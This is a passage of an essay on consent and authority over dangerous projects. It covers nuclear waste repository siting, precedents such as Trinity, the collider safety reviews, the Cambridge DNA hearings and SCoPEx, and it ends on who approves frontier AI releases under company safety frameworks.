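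The Swedish payments were unusual. Before SKB chose between the two municipalities, all sides agreed that the loser would receive three quarters of the money because the winner would get the jobs. Neither council could therefore get a larger share by winning, but both had a reason to stay in the competition until the end.

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which is funded by the owners of the waste, invited communities to come forward in 2010, and 22 did. It promised that any community could leave before signing a binding agreement. By 2024 two areas remained, both in Ontario. In Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in the northwest, 77 per cent of poll participants supported continuing, and the council declared the town willing in July. In South Bruce, in southern Ontario, 51 per cent voted yes in an October referendum. Members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in November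 to continue, and the organisation chose the northwestern site later that month.

The Nation said its members had voted for detailed studies of the site, not for the repository itself. It will judge the results in its own review, alongside the federal one. Its power to refuse is the strongest in the table, because the Nation can still use it after learning what is in the ground. The repository also needs federal approval and a licence, and the organisation does not expect to open it before the 2040s.

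### Cumbria withdraws

In January 2013, three councils in Cumbria, in northwest England, voted on whether to let the government start looking for a site there. Copeland contains Sellafield, where most of Britain's nuclear waste already sits in surface stores, and its leaders voted 6 to 1 to continue. Allerdale's leaders also voted in favour. The county council's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against, and because the government had promised to proceed only if both the borough and county councils agreed, the process ended there.

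The public was more favourable than the county's leaders. In a poll the year before, 68 per cent of people in Copeland and 53 per cent in Cumbria as a whole had supported continuing. The leaders had doubts about the geology and feared for the Lake District's reputation. They also objected that the right to withdraw later rested on government policy, not statute. This was reasonable, since a council that agrees to an early step because it can withdraw later needs to know that a future minister can't remove that right.

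The government began a new search for a site in 2018, under a policy that requires a direct test of local opinion before anyone builds. Lincolnshire's county council pulled out in 2025, leaving only areas on the Cumbrian coast.

### The United States after Yucca Mountain

When the Obama administration gave up on Yucca Mountain, it appointed a Blue Ribbon Commission to propose a new policy. In January 2012 the commission recommended that the government find sites by consent, in stages, and give the task to a new organisation outside the Department of Energy. The commission prescribed no referendum or other test, leaving each state, tribe and town to decide how to give or refuse consent. It said the best sign of consent would be a willingness to sign a legally enforceable agreement.

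Congress has not passed a law requiring the consent of states and local governments to host nuclear waste. Bills that would require it have stalled in committee, the Pahrump Valley Times reports in *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Yucca Mountain is still the only site that Congress has authorised for study as a permanent repository, although nobody is paying to develop it.

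Private companies meanwhile proposed to store the fuel on the surface for decades. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed one of them, Interim Storage Partners, to store it in Andrews County, Texas, despite a new state law against it. Texas and a local landowner sued, and an appeals court cancelled the licence. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment 6–3 in *NRC v. Texas*.

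Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that only a party to a licensing proceeding may challenge the result in court, and that neither Texas nor the landowner had become one. The Court did not decide whether the Commission may license such storage facilities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that the Commission may not license them, and that Texas had participated enough in the proceeding to challenge the license in court.

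Texas lost the case but has so far kept the waste out. The company said it would not continue without the state's consent, according to the Texas Tribune's *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage* (2025). Another company, Holtec, then cancelled its plans for a similar store in New Mexico. World Nuclear News' *Holtec cancels plans for New Mexico interim storage facility* reports that Holtec's partners there included two cities and two counties that wanted the project, but a 2023 state law forbade such storage without the state's agreement, and Holtec called the way forward "untenable". Evidently a federal licence is of little use to a company if the state is determined to stop the project.

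The Trump administration has made the waste part of a larger offer. In January 2026 it invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would make, reprocess and dispose of nuclear fuel and might also include reactors and data centres. It estimated that the campuses could bring up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. In KUNC's *Idaho, Utah among finalists for nuclear waste, nuclear technology sites* (2026), the lawyer Michael Gerrard said the waste was bundled with other facilities because a waste store by itself creates very few jobs. Twenty-six states applied, and in July five signed memorandums that Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) describes as non-binding.

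On 1 December the Department of Energy announced that it was drafting host agreements with Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah. Idaho's government says it is still negotiating too, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). None of these agreements is final, and Congress would have to approve a new disposal site first, as KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026) notes.

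The programme asks governors, and local governments have had mixed success in making themselves heard. Six Oklahoma cities have shown significant interest, according to KGOU's *Hurdles remain in Oklahoma’s path to nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026). In Tennessee, commissioners in Rhea, Clay and Morgan counties voted against the campus in the autumn. WPLN News' *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (2026) lists all three among the counties the state is still examining. These counties could end up making the same complaint about their state that Nevada made about the federal government.

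### Paying people to agree

*The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports a 1993 survey that tested whether payment makes people more willing to host nuclear waste. The Swiss government was then looking for a place to bury low- and medium-level waste. Interviewers asked 305 people in central Switzerland, where the village of Wolfenschiessen was a leading candidate, whether they would accept the repository in their community, and about 51 per cent said yes. The interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum of about $2,200, $4,400 or $6,500, depending on the respondent. Acceptance fell to 25 per cent, although economists usually expect payment to increase it.

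Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Many people were willing to carry their share of a national burden, but once somebody offered to pay, they judged the repository as a deal and found it not good enough. Others may have felt that the government was trying to bribe them. That would be a different reaction from losing one's sense of duty, but a yes-or-no answer does not show which reaction a person had.

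People may instead have taken the money as a sign of danger, since nobody would need to pay the neighbours of a harmless building. When the interviewers asked about this, only about 6 per cent saw a link between the size of the payment and the size of the risk. That is some evidence against this explanation, although people do not always know why they changed their minds. Respondents might also have refused in order to get a higher offer. When the interviewers raised the offer for everyone who had refused, only one person accepted. This does not rule out bargaining, because someone holding out for even more money would have refused again.

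The design raises a further doubt, because everyone was asked first about accepting the waste without payment and then about accepting it with payment. No separate group heard only the offer of payment. Saying yes to the first question had no consequences and made the speaker look public-spirited, so some of the 51 per cent may never have been very firm. The second question then gave people a reason to think again.

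The 1994 vote in Wolfenschiessen also complicates the result. Voters there accepted the repository after the developer had promised the village yearly payments. A majority can therefore survive an offer of money, though one vote cannot show how people would have voted without it. The payments were to go to the village rather than to each resident, which may have made them look less like a bribe and more like a fair return.

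The survey is still a problem for anyone who infers consent from prices, as economists do with wages for dangerous jobs. If more people agree to host the waste without payment than with it, there is no single sum at which they "accept" the risk, and their answer depends partly on who is asking and why.

### What a host's agreement establishes

The seven councillors who voted no in Eurajoki, and the people who agreed with them, will also live near the repository. A council's vote is public authorisation rather than each resident's consent, and it covers only the people the council represents.

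Whether a community has consented then depends on where its boundary is drawn. Copeland said yes, but its county, Cumbria, said no. Wolfenschiessen said yes in 1994, but voters in its canton, Nidwalden, said no in 1995 and again in 2002. In New Mexico the local governments were willing but the state was not, while in Tennessee the state is willing but several counties are not. The people closest to a site often have the most to gain from it, especially where a nuclear plant already employs them, and people further away may share the danger without getting jobs. Requiring both groups to agree, as Britain did in 2013, seems fairest, but each additional veto makes it more likely that nobody will host the waste.

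Switzerland responded to this difficulty by abolishing the cantons' veto. In 2022 the national waste cooperative proposed Nördlich Lägern, close to the German border, as the site for all the country's radioactive waste. Swiss voters can demand a national referendum on the proposal, but Germans across the Rhine can only comment on it.

The Canadian site is about 40 kilometres west of Ignace, outside the town's limits. Eagle Lake First Nation challenged the choice in court, arguing that the land is also in its territory and that the waste organisation should have treated it as a host. Most of the fuel will also have to travel more than 1,000 kilometres from southern Ontario, through towns that had no say. Giving every town on the route a veto would probably end the project, and each town's exposure is brief, but a crash would harm people who were not asked. Sweden has largely avoided this problem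 by choosing a coastal site and moving the fuel by ship.

When a poor town agrees to host waste for money, its poverty matters less than whether it could get decent services without the waste, and whether it had independent advice and time to change its mind. Ignace had lost mining and railway jobs, and C$170 million is a great deal for 1,200 people. A critic can say that a town which needs the money for ordinary services is not really free to refuse, but it would be condescending to tell residents that they are too poor to make a decision richer towns may make. Canada's process gave Ignace fourteen years, which was plenty of time. The same vote would mean much less if the government had first let the town's clinic close and then offered to reopen it in return for hosting the waste.

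American law has treated Indigenous nations inconsistently. The Western Shoshone have refused to accept a waste site at Yucca Mountain, which they claim under a treaty of 1863, but a tribe has its own right to disapprove a site only if it is on the tribe's reservation, and Yucca Mountain is not on one. The leaders of the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a very small tribe in Utah, wanted to be paid to store spent fuel on their reservation. Regulators licensed that project and the courts upheld the licence, as opponents recall in the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court nixes Beyond Nuclear’s CISF challenge*, but nobody built it. Utah's government fought the project for years and now wants a waste site of its own.

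None of these votes could include the people who will be alive when the canisters begin to fail. Posiva expects its repository to contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years, about twenty times as long as people have been writing. The US Environmental Protection Agency set different limits for different generations when it completed its rules for Yucca Mountain in 2008. For the first 10,000 years, the yearly dose to a person living nearby may not exceed 0.15 millisieverts. After that, and up to a million years, the limit is 1 millisievert, nearly seven times as much. The agency cited the greater uncertainty of very long forecasts, but that uncertainty is more clearly a reason to doubt the estimate than to allow people in the distant future a higher dose.

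The best defence of burial is that the waste already exists. According to WPLN News, more than 90,000 tons of it sit at 80 sites across the United States, within 50 miles of a third of the population. Those neighbours did not agree to permanent storage either. The Prairie Island Indian Community in Minnesota lives a few hundred metres from steel casks that the government had promised to take away. If the fuel stays on the surface, every later generation must guard and repackage it, whereas a sealed repository should need no attention. So when a town refuses, the risk stays with other people who have not consented, including those not yet born. This gives a government some reason to override a refusal as a last resort, though Nevada's experience suggests the attempt may fail.

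### A risk with no host community

That defence is much weaker for a danger that nobody has created yet. A government with spent fuel has to put it somewhere, but a company planning a technology that might cause a global catastrophe can choose not to build it. If the public refuses, some people lose the benefits, perhaps including medicines that would have saved them, but there is no new danger to manage unless a rival builds the technology instead.

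Host consent also works because developers can ask other places. When Malå refused, SKB could look elsewhere, and the people of Malå were out of danger. A town that turns away an AI company's data centre keeps its water and electricity, but it remains as exposed to a global catastrophe as the town that accepts the building. The accepting town can therefore agree only to the building, and has no more authority to accept the wider danger for the rest of the world than Ignace has to accept the waste for Winnipeg.

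The timing of the vote is easier to apply to other dangerous technologies. Eurajoki gave its answer before anyone had examined the rock at full depth, and Östhammar gave its answer after years of argument about the canisters. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed to the studies but kept the right to refuse the repository once it has seen them. In the same way, a public body could authorise research into a dangerous technology without authorising its release. It would need the power to refuse release, and developers who had already spent billions would press it not to use that power. Nevada shows why the people who want the project must not be able to overrule that body. When Guinn objected in 2002, the decision on whether to respect his objection went back to Congress, which had chosen the site.

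## Who decided in earlier cases where everyone was at stake?

There are few precedents for a public body with the power to refuse a technology that endangers everyone. Several times since 1942, scientists have asked whether something they were about to do might harm the whole world. In the first case, the scientists and their employers answered the question among themselves, but outsiders had a say in some later ones.

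| Case | Who judged the risk | Who decided | Who knew beforehand | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity nuclear test, 1945 | Physicists on the project | The general in charge and the laboratory's director | Insiders | The same two men, or the President |
| RHIC collider, New York, 2000 | Physicists whom the laboratory chose | The laboratory and the Department of Energy | The public | The department or Congress |
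| Large Hadron Collider, Geneva, 2008 | Physicists, mostly from the laboratory | The laboratory and its member states | The public | The member states |
| Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1977 | A board of residents | The city council | The public | The city council |
| SCoPEx balloon test, Sweden, 2021 | The researchers and an advisory committee | Harvard and the launch company | The public, though nobody had consulted the Saami | Harvard or the launch company |
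| Riskiest US nuclear space launches, under rules of 2019 | The agency responsible and a federal review board | The President | The public, in most cases | The President |
| Mirror bacteria, not yet made | Biologists | Nobody so far | The public | Funders and governments |

### The fear of igniting the air

In the summer of 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat, and the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled working on the problem and finding ignition "incredibly unlikely".

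J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory, was so alarmed that a bomb might ignite the air that he took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that the two men thought more experiments were needed to confirm that this would not happen. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains that they kept working on the bomb while they tried to quantify the risk because they feared a German bomb and saw no other option.

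The calculation people now cite is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the explosion, although Häggström, who treats the test as a precedent for releasing AI models, writes as though they finished it beforehand. There were earlier calculations, including Bethe's, and there are references to an unpublished report of 1943.

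A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it, so LA-602 compares the two rates. The air loses energy mainly through x-rays given off by fast electrons, which escape because the air is transparent to them. Where the three physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made ignition more likely. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their size allows. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

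The three physicists were less confident on the last page. They wrote that some more complicated kind of burning remained a "distant probability". They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable". Wiescher and Langanke point out that when the bomb went off in 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured this in the 1950s and found fusion less likely than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the figures.

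### Three in a million

Compton is the only person involved who is said to have named an acceptable risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine in 1959, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces passages from the interview. According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of the explosion vaporising the earth above about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower and the work continued.

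Bethe denied this in print in 1976, writing that ignition was simply impossible and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agrees that no calculation could have produced such a number, and LA-602 contains nothing like it. But Kent notes that Compton never corrected Buck, although the story made Compton look as if he had gambled with humanity, and infers that Compton probably did say it. When Kent had someone ask Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

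If Compton did hold this view, it was a very permissive one. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. The view is also hard to reconcile with his other remark to Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. By July 1945 that was no longer the choice, since Germany had surrendered in May.

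### Who decided on Trinity

General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, ordered the test for 16 July. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, explains that President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. It rained that night, and the rain could have brought concentrated fallout down on people nearby. Groves and Oppenheimer could not postpone the test beyond the start of the talks, so they delayed it from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m., although more people would then be awake to see it. In the last 45 seconds, only a malfunction or Donald Hornig, a young chemist with his hand on a switch, waiting for an order to abort, could have stopped it.

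Several people at the Trinity test site had heard that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would. James Conant, a senior government science adviser, was stunned by the length of the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists had taken the question to the civilian authorities above them.

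The people of New Mexico knew nothing of the test or its dangers. The army had evicted ranching families from the land, and the builders did not know what the site was for. Carr describes two press releases that officials had prepared. One said that an ammunition dump had exploded. The other, for use if fallout forced an evacuation, added that the dump had contained gas shells. An evacuation unit of 144 soldiers stood by with 140 vehicles. Three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer had written that no community would receive a serious dose of radiation, even under the most extreme assumptions.

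He was wrong about this. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, has documented that people nearby were exposed to potentially hazardous contamination and that National Cancer Institute researchers link the fallout to additional thyroid cancers. The National Park Service's *Trinity Test Downwinders* confirms that the project's leaders did not inform the people living downwind. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) cites a Centers for Disease Control finding that residents received no warning before the blast and no information about health hazards after it. It adds that infant deaths downwind rose sharply in the three months after the test, although this does not prove that fallout caused them.

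The same small group judged two risks in secret, correctly assessing the danger to everybody but misjudging the danger to people living nearby.

### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Newspapers reported a fear that it might destroy the planet. The scenario that reviewers took most seriously involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unusual kind of matter. If a negatively charged strangelet could exist and survive, it might absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the earth.

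John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists to assess the danger, and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made its own assessment. Both groups found strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist, and both looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years and the Moon has survived, so dangerous strangelets must be rare or impossible. The CERN group made a similar argument from how rarely stars explode.

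Arguments of this kind give upper bounds on the risk. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied these bounds by a world population of six billion.

| Bound on catastrophe over RHIC's ten years | Chance | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven reviewers, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven reviewers, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

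The CERN group had called its bound safe and stringent. Kent replied that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. To keep expected deaths below one, the chance of catastrophe would have to be below about 1 in 6 billion.

Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which rejected a risk above one in a million per year of an event that would typically kill about five people. The world's population was about a billion times that number, so the corresponding limit for killing everyone is 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. If the earth could support ten billion people for another billion years, and each lived for a century, a catastrophe would also prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives makes the limit ten million times stricter, at 1 in 10²² per year, though Kent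 concedes that counting them is controversial.

Kent accepts that the true risk was probably zero, and stresses that the Moon's survival is compatible with zero risk. He criticizes only the two groups' initial suggestion that the bounds were reassuring on their own. Anyone who relies on a bound has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the chance by the world's population, but anyone who rejects this method needs another way to account for the size of the disaster.

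People at both laboratories discussed a different defence of RHIC. We already live with the risk of a large asteroid impact, so perhaps we should not mind a smaller risk from an experiment. Kent answers that an industry which killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that they would all have died of something within 120 years. He has more sympathy for the argument that RHIC's benefits might outweigh a small risk, but says that Brookhaven never made that case.

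In the first version of their paper, the Brookhaven reviewers had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. After Kent objected, they removed the remark and recalculated the bound. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, quotes the sentence they added, in which they declined to decide "what is an acceptible upper limit". (Johnson also queried one of Kent's own figures, which turned out to be double what it should have been, and Kent corrected it in 2015.)

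The reviewers were honest in describing the danger and leaving others to say how much of it was acceptable, but nobody did, including the laboratory. As Kent understood it, the US government's authorisation of the experiments was based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to obtain authorisation again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

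### Why the courts stayed out

CERN prepared more carefully for its Large Hadron Collider. It commissioned safety reviews in 2003 and 2008. Five physicists, most of them CERN staff, wrote the second review and extended the cosmic-ray argument to tiny black holes. They argued that if the collider could make stable black holes, cosmic rays would have made them too, and some would have lodged in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Yet these stars have survived for a very long time. CERN published the second review before it switched the collider on in September 2008.

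Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop American participation in CERN's Large Hadron Collider until the government had completed an environmental review. The judge dismissed the case, ruling that the law on environmental reviews did not apply because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the project's cost and did not control it. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. It held that a speculative fear of future harm gave Wagner no standing to sue, and that the American government, only an observer at CERN, could not have prevented the harm anyway.

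Germany was a full member of CERN, and a German citizen asked the country's Constitutional Court to make the government act. The court refused in 2010. It said she had to explain coherently how the catastrophe could happen, however great the harm she feared.

None of these judges found that the risk was acceptable. The American courts decided that they lacked jurisdiction, and the German court decided that the complainant had not shown enough for it to consider the question. This is understandable, since judges are poorly placed to settle a dispute in particle physics and almost anyone can allege that something will end the world. But a person who believed that CERN was endangering her life had no tribunal that would decide whether CERN was entitled to do so.

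### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

The German court's position conflicts with a principle that the philosopher Huw Price defends in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023): the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price was criticising commentators who dismiss the idea that AI could cause human extinction, but he thinks the rule applies to any hazardous activity. He places the burden of proof mainly on those who want to set a catastrophic risk aside, because wrongly ignoring it could do so much harm.

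Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the booster rockets fail. NASA officials pressed the engineers' employer to change its advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

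Price suggests using commercial aviation to set a very rough upper limit on the risk we might accept from a technology that could destroy the species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one in 10 million flights. But his argument is mostly about which risks to take seriously, and deciding which risks to accept needs a different threshold. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths, which is easily enough to justify an investigation but far more than Kent would accept. A flight is also over within hours, and Price does not say what period of AI development should count as one flight.

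Critics answer that the rule would let anyone block anything by describing a bad enough disaster. Price replies that we must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. That works well for Trinity, where Teller raised the worry and the experts investigated it. It works less well when the experts all want the experiment to go ahead, as most particle physicists did with the colliders. Kent therefore recommends agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it.

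### A city council and its scientists

In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which transfers genes from one organism to another. Some biologists feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. Scientists had already debated the danger among themselves, including at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had drawn up safety rules for the researchers it funded. But several Harvard biologists opposed the new laboratory, and when a local newspaper reported the dispute, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings.

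The city council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments, at first for three months. The city then appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. It included a nurse, a structural engineer and, as chairman, a former mayor who sold heating oil. The board spent more than 100 hours on the subject and held a debate between supporters and opponents of the research. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under somewhat stricter rules than the federal ones, with a city committee to oversee it. The council made these recommendations law in February.

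Many scientists had expected ignorance and panic, but the board showed neither. The delay lasted about seven months, and biotechnology companies later flocked to the city. Although the board let the work proceed and the feared epidemic never came, it achieved something, because residents found out what their neighbours were doing and attached conditions to it. Nobody in New Mexico could do that in 1945. But a refusal would have bound only the city, and Harvard's biologists could have taken the same experiments, and the danger, to another town.

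### The balloon that never flew

Harvard researchers faced stronger opposition over geoengineering, the subject of Wong's work on consent. Their experiment, SCoPEx, would eventually have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up, to study how sunlight-reflecting particles behave there. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any dust.

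In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the Nordic countries and Russia, joined three Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the flight be cancelled. They objected that nobody had consulted the Saami, and that the work was a step towards a technology that could be catastrophic for the whole planet. The following month an advisory committee set up by Harvard to review the project recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. The launch company withdrew. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having flown the balloon.

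The experiment posed negligible physical danger, since an airliner puts far more material into the air. The researchers could reasonably argue that a small experiment commits nobody to spraying the stratosphere, and that ignorance would be dangerous if a desperate government later started spraying. The Saami Council replied that development and deployment cannot be cleanly separated. The council had no legal veto, but its objection succeeded because the researchers needed a launch site and had promised to listen to their committee.

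It is also unclear whom the Saami Council spoke for. It had a good claim to speak for people under the flight path, but it had no better claim to decide whether geoengineering should be developed at all than farmers in India or Bangladesh, who might suffer more from extreme heat and were not consulted either.

### Launches that need the President

A few American rules assign the decision to more senior officials as the danger grows. Under NSPM-20, a presidential memorandum of August 2019, federal agencies sort spacecraft carrying nuclear material into three tiers.

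| Tier | What puts a launch in it | Who approves a federal launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times a standard reference quantity | The head of the agency responsible |
| II | More material than that; a reactor with low-enriched uranium; or at least a 1 in a million chance of an accident that gives someone 50 to 250 millisieverts | The head of the agency, after review by a board from several agencies |
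| III | At least a 1 in a million chance of an accident that gives someone more than 250 millisieverts; or a reactor with highly enriched uranium | The President |

A dose of 250 millisieverts is about a hundred times the average person's annual dose in Britain. The scheme resembles the military standard under which a higher risk needs a more senior signature. Here the most senior person is elected, which gives the decision a better claim to public authorisation than Groves's order had. But the President is hardly neutral, because he heads the government that wants to launch.

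The tiers depend on the dose to the most exposed person, regardless of how many people would receive it. The people exposed may not be Americans. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada, whose residents had no say in choosing the Soviet government.

An earlier American directive, from 1977, covered both nuclear launches and scientific experiments that might have large-scale environmental effects. NSPM-20 covers only launches.

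### Pathogens and mirror life

Governments have real power when they review research on dangerous pathogens, because they pay for much of it. In 2011 two teams with American funding announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared an escaped virus could start a pandemic. The US government has changed its rules for such work several times since.

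President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 ended federal funding in China and other countries of concern for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The order also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. In July, NIH suspended dozens of projects. The deadline passed in September without a new policy, so scientists had to stop work without knowing the rules for resuming it. For research without federal funding, the order called only for a strategy, so privately funded laboratories could continue, as could laboratories in other countries.

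The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same one. A mirror bacterium, made from molecules of the opposite handedness, might be invisible to the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had given up their own work towards a mirror cell, warned in *Science* that such an organism could cause lethal infections across much of the living world. They proposed that nobody make one unless strong evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

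In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but it cannot impose one. Researchers still disagree about where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would bring a living mirror cell much closer. For now restraint depends on scientists and their funders. Restraint is easier because a mirror bacterium is probably at least a decade away and almost nobody stands to gain much from making one.

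### What a good outcome can prove

Outsiders could intervene only when they learned of the danger in time, which usually required a dissenter among the experts. Harvard's own biologists alerted Cambridge, and the mirror-life researchers raised the alarm about their own field. Opponents of the colliders got publicity, but it was not enough because nobody who would listen to them controlled anything that CERN needed. In the other cases, the Cambridge council controlled the building, the Swedish company the launch site and NIH the grants. Intervention was also easier when a delay did little harm. Harvard lost a few months, whereas Groves believed that he could not keep the President waiting for even a few days.

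The world survived every activity that went ahead, but that is very little evidence that the people in charge deserved our trust. If Trinity had carried a 1 in 10 chance of igniting the atmosphere, we would still have had a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and otherwise nobody would have been left to hold Compton responsible. The best reason to think that he and Oppenheimer judged correctly is the physics, which later measurements confirmed.

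A good record can give people a reason to defer to a decision-maker in ordinary matters. Passengers trust an airline partly because it has landed safely thousands of times and they would have heard about any accidents. But decision-makers who risk a catastrophe that nobody would survive have a perfect record of avoiding it until it happens, however careless they have been.

A perfect record would show that the decisions were good, as the retired chemist's was, but not that the people who made them had the right to do so. If the Cambridge board had turned down a harmless laboratory, it would have made a mistake, but the city would still have had the right to decide. Groves gave the order at Trinity with the authority of an army at war. That authority was broad, but it is hard to see how it could have included the right to accept a risk to the atmosphere.

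## Who accepts the catastrophic risks of frontier AI now?

Company executives approve the release of frontier AI models, and they mostly follow rules that their own companies wrote. Groves at least gave his order as an officer of an elected government.

Many of these rules date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) records that 27 countries and the European Union said at the same summit that they would define such thresholds too. Both groups promised to take advice from a range of trusted outsiders. A year later, Khlaaf and Myers West found that governments had still not agreed how much risk from AI to tolerate.

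The companies set out their rules in documents usually called safety frameworks. Each one lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve companies that had published one. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised a framework but not published it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never promised one.

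### Who signs

At OpenAI, staff test a new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior people from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), this group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. Leadership can also decide without the group. The framework makes leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks," a provision that Stelling and colleagues quote.

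Anthropic's procedure under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, was similar. Staff wrote one report on what a model could do and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

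Google DeepMind has become less open about who decides. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils, but version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with some feedback from outside | The company, which names no particular body |
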